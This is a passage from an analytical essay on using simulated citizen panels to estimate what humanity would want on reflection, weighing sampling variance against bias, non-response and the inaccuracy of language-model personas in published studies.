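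A lottery has other advantages. Spada and his co-author value random selection as a fair way to stop organised groups from taking over a discussion. When the Obama White House invited the public to submit questions and vote on them, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalizing marijuana, after a campaign by a group that supported legalization. De Azevedo and Gölz cite philosophers who value lotteries because they keep improper reasons from influencing a choice between equally acceptable options. They also note that unpredictable selection makes bribery harder.

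It is difficult to tell whether the options are equally acceptable. Benadè and colleagues argue that if panels meet repeatedly, a group underrepresented on one may be overrepresented on another, but this may not make up for a bad decision on the first panel's topic. A panel that sets an AI's goals may decide only once. A lottery may lose almost nothing when the verdicts differ little in value to humanity, or when the outcome of a discussion among everyone would itself depend on chance. But if the AI has already run 20 panels and their disagreement comes from the draw, choosing one at random ignores the evidence from the other 19. If 52% of the population is in favour and each panel has 100 members, a randomly chosen panel gives the minority's verdict 34% of the time, while pooling the votes of all 20 does so about 4% of the time.

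## Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

Pooling the votes of 20 panels removes most of the sampling error, but not errors that all 20 panels share. If the simulation makes everyone a little too cautious, or if the people who refuse to take part tend to think alike, every panel's verdict is shifted away from the target verdict in the same direction.

When people reflect alone, the mean squared error of a panel's average is

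σ²/*n* + *b*²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual views, *n* is the number of members and *b* is the bias. Adding members shrinks only the first term. The two terms are equal when *n* = σ²/*b*², which for an evenly split vote and a bias of 3 points is about 280 people. In a larger panel, most of the error is bias.

Suppose 52% of humanity would say yes, but a fault in the simulation lowers support to 49%.

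| Members | Wrong majority, no fault | Wrong majority, with the fault | Two panels agree, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 58% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 74% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 98% | 96% |

When the same fault biases every panel, larger panels are wrong more often and also agree with one another more often. Repeated draws measure only the scatter between panels. If 20 panels of 10,000 people returned nearly the same figure, a designer would have good evidence that the variance is small but could not tell from this how large the bias is.

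### People who never enter the panel

Even when a fair draw determines who is invited, people choose whether to accept. To recruit Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people in 2020, the organisers invited 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people. Only 1,715 of them volunteered, or 2.9%, within the usual range of 2 to 5%.

To correct for this, Flanigan and colleagues need to know how likely each volunteer was to accept. Organisers know nothing about the people who did not reply, so the researchers compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from a general population survey. Their model calculates a person's chance of accepting by multiplying a probability shared by everyone by one probability for each recorded characteristic, such as age or education. By these estimates, highly educated, older, urban and male residents were more willing than others, and the least willing type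 of volunteer had a 0.78% chance of accepting. In a simulated population of 60 million built from the estimates, the correction gave everyone almost the same chance of a seat, whereas the selection program then in use gave some people less than half their fair chance.

The correction assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, that this chance depends only on the recorded characteristics, and that each characteristic affects it independently. It also needs enough invitations. People who were "not at all concerned" about climate change were due 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four of the volunteers said they held that view, so no selection method could have filled all of those seats. The researchers left climate concern out of their main analysis.

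An AI running simulated reflection would also face refusals from people who do not want their minds recorded. It could not reach some other people, and it might model some badly because it had little data in their language. Suppose people who distrust AI refuse twice as often as everyone else and would also, on reflection, oppose the AI's plans. The sample would then understate opposition. If distrust is equally common in every age group, country and level of education, weighting by those characteristics would not reduce this bias at all. The AI could instead model the refusers from public information, but that would replace a selection error with a simulation error.

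### How 80 million people can be worth 400

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the cost of this kind of selection. Give each person in the population an opinion *G*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a marker *R*, which is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* over the whole population is *f*, the fraction sampled. The share of yeses in the sample is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, so the sample's error is

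[average(*RG*) − average(*R*) × average(*G*)]/*f*

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and that of *G* is σ. Dividing by *f* gives

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

This is an exact identity that holds however the sample came about. A random sample of *n* people has a typical squared error of σ²/*n*, ignoring the finite-population correction. Setting the two squared errors equal shows how many randomly drawn people the sample is worth:

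*f*/((1 − *f*)ρ²)

If *f* is 1% and ρ is 0.005, the effective sample size is 404. With this small correlation, a sample of 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, is about as accurate as 400 people drawn at random.

If humanity is evenly divided, a correlation of 0.005 between supporting a proposal and joining the sample means that about 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents join. Supporters then make up 52.5% of the sample, an error of 2.5 points, which equals the standard error of a random sample of 400. An analyst who treated the 80 million people as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.01 points. Meng warns that the larger a dataset is, the more confident analysts become in such mistaken estimates.

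A correlation of 0.005 between joining and being a supporter is impossible for a panel of 1,000 drawn from humanity. Even if every member were a supporter, the correlation would be only about 0.00035, because nearly everyone on both sides is outside the panel. Comparing the rates at which the two sides join is easier for small panels. If supporters are 5% more likely than average to join and opponents 5% less likely, the bias is 2.5 points at any panel size. Counting both bias and variance, a panel of 1,000 is then as accurate as a random sample of 286 people, and a panel of 80 million is as accurate as a random sample of 400.

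Meng chose a correlation of 0.005 because a large survey before the 2016 US election implied one of about that size between supporting Donald Trump and not responding. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for 2024 and found a correlation of −0.0030 among confirmed voters. The survey's unweighted state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each predicted Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 people. Texas's 4,222 respondents were equivalent to 19 random people, and Wyoming's 88 were equivalent to 17. Excluding respondents who did not vote reduced the typical error in Trump's share only from 13 points to 12.

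Weighting can help, since halving the correlation quadruples the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. But random selection from humanity keeps the correlation near 1/√*N*, or about 0.00001, and Meng thinks estimated weights are unlikely to come close to that. Chooi instead used the 2016 correlations to predict the 2024 bias and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. This worked because the two biases were similar and the 2016 election result was known. The correlation can't be calculated from the sample alone, since it contains nobody with *R* = 0, and there is no census of reflected views to calculate it from.

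Survey reports often give an effective sample size that resembles Meng's but leaves out the bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual figure counts only the extra variance from unequal weights. A badly biased survey with nearly equal weights can therefore report an effective size close to its full size.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's measure assesses a survey's suitability for only one purpose. The article responds to a study by Bradley and others, who found that two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had smaller margins of error but more bias than a small poll. It argues that a large survey can still be suitable for tracking trends or allocating resources between regions. A bias does cancel when it is the same in two figures and one is subtracted from the other. Similarly, an error that lowers support for two options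 by 3 points each does not change which is ahead, but it could stop both from reaching a 90% threshold.

### Simulated Koreans and a real panel

Meng's identity assumes that the recorded opinions are accurate, which is a large assumption when a language model supplies them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested it with 640 Korean personas, which are descriptions of fictional people that a model is told to imitate. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each had a short life story. They answered eight policy questions from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

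Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a given position differed from the share of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. For example, nearly all the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, while real respondents split 61 to 39. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group to be more favourable than another, the personas showed the same order in 49 and the opposite order in 51.

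Without any persona, the model's answers differed from the survey results by 41 points on average. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, but adding a life story did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The other five models tested had gaps of 23 to 31 points, and a set of American personas had a gap of 33 points.

The personas' answers were also too alike. The researchers gave them the original questionnaires, which asked for a first and second choice from a longer list. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

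Next, the personas debated for three rounds in rooms of six, with three on each side. They answered one another's points, and between 35 and 50% changed sides. As a control, the researchers reran the debates with each persona seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, these monologues produced almost the same average split as the debates, so most of the apparent persuasion did not need another speaker. On six of the seven questions tested, rooms ended with similar splits whether they had started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly divided. Repeated draws of such a panel would agree because its membership hardly affects the result.

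The last test used a real deliberative poll, in which a South Korean panel considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The researchers built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents and ran 83 rooms of six. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models. After the debates it ranged from 31% to 49%, so all six reached the opposite verdict to the real panel. A designer who checked the models against one another would have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

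All six models could correctly state the real panel's decision when asked directly, but giving the plant a fictional name moved no model more than 2 points closer to the panel's result, so recall of the decision does not explain the failure. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models, because each agent had only five facts about its respondent, while the real panel also had expert presentations, moderators and much more time. The agents usually identified which groups of respondents were more favourable at the start.

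### Why uniform stand-ins look precise

When personas vary less than real people, sampling error looks smaller than it is, because it is estimated from how much the members of the sample differ. On one housing question, 98% of personas chose the same side, compared with 53% of real respondents. To estimate support to within 3 points at 95% confidence, the sample-size formula gives 84 people using the personas' split and 1,063 using the real one.

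Repeated draws do not correct the mistake. Panels of near-identical personas all return nearly the same figure, so the measured variation between draws is also too small, which looks like convergence. The personas were nearly unanimous on flexible work. In a random sample of people, that result would show that only about 1% of the population disagrees, but 39% of real respondents did.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) shows that getting the percentages right on each question is not enough. Kumagae and Kaneko treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point in space and measured how far real Americans were from the nearest simulated respondent. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest other real person, using people at the poorly covered end of the range. A ratio of 1 between the two distances would mean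 that the simulated group covers the population as well as a second human sample does.

Six models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.37 on two surveys. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real percentages for that question did better in the main tests, with 1.16 and 1.25. Those percentages gave it an advantage, but adjusting the models' answers to match them still left ratios of 1.13 to 1.23. Some models produced mostly typical people, and others produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Either failure matters when a panel has to find a small group with an unusual and intense objection. Uniform members also lower the estimate of missing views described earlier, which depends on how many members hold a view nobody else on the panel shares.

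### What detailed records can achieve

Simulations based on much more information about each person do better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave them surveys. In the 2026 revision, a model predicted each person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer. With demographic facts alone, it was right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer (59.3%). With both the interview and the surveys, it was right 72.8% of the time. People who answered the same questions again two weeks later matched their first answers 79.5% of the time.

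The detailed records also reduced the errors that matter most for a panel. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread, and the average bias on a question fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. But choices in games played for money did not become more accurate, because the simulated players still behaved too much like profit-maximizers.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports good results without interviews. Its system starts from a conventional statistical reference, which a language model then adjusts. In European opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, far better than the Korean personas. However, these surveys belonged to the same series as its training data. An AI estimating reflected values would also have no such statistical reference.

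A stand-in may not need to copy a person exactly if the group's result stays the same. Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use this standard in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. In their data, groups of three to five British participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized it and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write a participant's criticism from that person's opinion and their earlier contributions on other questions. Even when models wrote all the criticisms, the revised statement scored little or no worse on predicted approval.

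Real people still wrote the opinions, but another model predicted the approval. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms. This hides errors in any single stand-in, so the procedure tolerates inaccurate simulation, but it also makes the procedure poor at detecting a strong minority objection.

The effect of a simulation's errors on a panel's verdict depends on their direction and the threshold for approval, as well as on how many people the simulation gets wrong. Suppose it gets 20% of people wrong at random, with the same error rate for yes and no. If true support is 60%, measured support is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The majority is still right, although a panel needs nearly three times as many members to detect the smaller margin. But true support of 95% would be measured as 77% and fail a 90% threshold. If all the errors turn no into yes, a simulation that gets only 12%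 of people wrong can measure 40% support as 52%.

All these tests compare simulations with what people say now, or after a few days of discussion. A model could reproduce present opinions perfectly and still mispredict how people would change over a thousand years of thought.

### Faults in the reflection procedure

Even perfect models of people can share an error if they all receive the same misleading briefing. In the Shin-Kori test, the researchers gave every agent a short summary of both sides' arguments. Reading it lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while the real panel's support rose by 2.3 points after its own study period. The wording of a question can matter more. When the personas had to choose between developing renewable energy and developing recycling technology, 12% chose renewables. The equivalent figure was 94% with the original questionnaire,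 which listed eight technologies, and 51% among real respondents. A panel of 640 has a standard error of about 1 point in either format, so repeated draws would cluster around 12% or 94%.

A flaw in the briefing is harder to define than a refusal or a bad simulation. If the briefing leaves out the best objection to a plan, a discussion among all of humanity would start from the same briefing, so a panel that approves the plan may exactly match the verdict all of humanity would reach. The error is in that verdict, which no longer represents what people would want if they knew more.

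A designer can look for such faults by keeping the people fixed and varying the procedure. The AI restores the same stored members and runs them with briefings by different authors, reordered options, reworded questions, or facts before arguments instead of after them. Suppose three briefings give 62%, 55% and 48% support on the same panel of 1,000. The standard deviation between briefings is 7 points, compared with a sampling error of 1.6 points, so the next step is to improve or diversify the briefings. Averaging the three results leaves a standard error of about 4 points if the authors' mistakes are independent, but it does not remove a blind spot that all three authors share.

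Some checks need no knowledge of the right answer. Jang and colleagues showed agents the same argument against their current position under different labels. Between 81% and 93% of agents changed sides when the label presented the argument as their own previous statement, compared with between 10% and 57% when it named another participant as the source. A simulation of careful reasoners should not show such a difference, because only the label changed. The monologue control is another such check, since a procedure that is supposed to let people learn from one another should give different results when they can't hear one another.

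Passing these tests doesn't prove that a procedure is sound. Comparing its results with real deliberation can reveal faults that every version shares, but only for reflection short enough for real people to complete. Leike considered this comparison the best check on his simulated panels.

### More people or better models of each

A designer with a fixed budget can spend it on adding people, which reduces the variance, or on modelling each person better, which can reduce the bias. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, counting only such payments, $60,000 would buy 1,000 detailed records. If a bare demographic record cost $1, the same budget would buy 60,000 of those.

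If the standard deviation of people's answers is the unit, the variance of the panel's average is about 1/*n*, and the bias is 0.16 for detailed records and 0.31 for demographic ones. The typical error (root mean squared error) is 0.163 for the 1,000 people with detailed records and 0.31 for the 60,000 with demographic ones. A panel of 15 people with detailed records, costing $900, would have a slightly smaller typical error than all 60,000 demographic records.

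Shorter interviews are a less extreme way to save money. In a test of models that had only the interviews, removing 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. If a record based on a shorter interview cost $12, the budget would cover 5,000 people. But the variance with 1,000 people is already so small that the change would reduce the total error only if the bias, now 0.16, stayed below 0.1625.

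Spending more on each person eventually stops being worthwhile. Assume, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in spending per person above $60 halves the bias:

| Spending per person | People | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| $60 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.163 |
| $600 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.128 |
| $6,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.319 |

Under this assumption, the best panel has about 180 people at $330 each, with a typical error of 0.12. With ten times the budget, it would have about 430 people at $1,400 each, so most of the extra money would go into better models.

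Some improvements need to be made only once for the whole panel, so they take fewer resources per person as the panel grows. Park and colleagues, for example, raised accuracy to 75.2% by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. But nobody has real answers from idealized reflection to train on.

The calculation also changes when a few people have very strong preferences. A panel of 180 has only a 16% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 0.1% of humanity. In the earlier example, where a group of that size objected intensely, even a perfectly modelled panel needed about 265,000 members to be 99% reliable.
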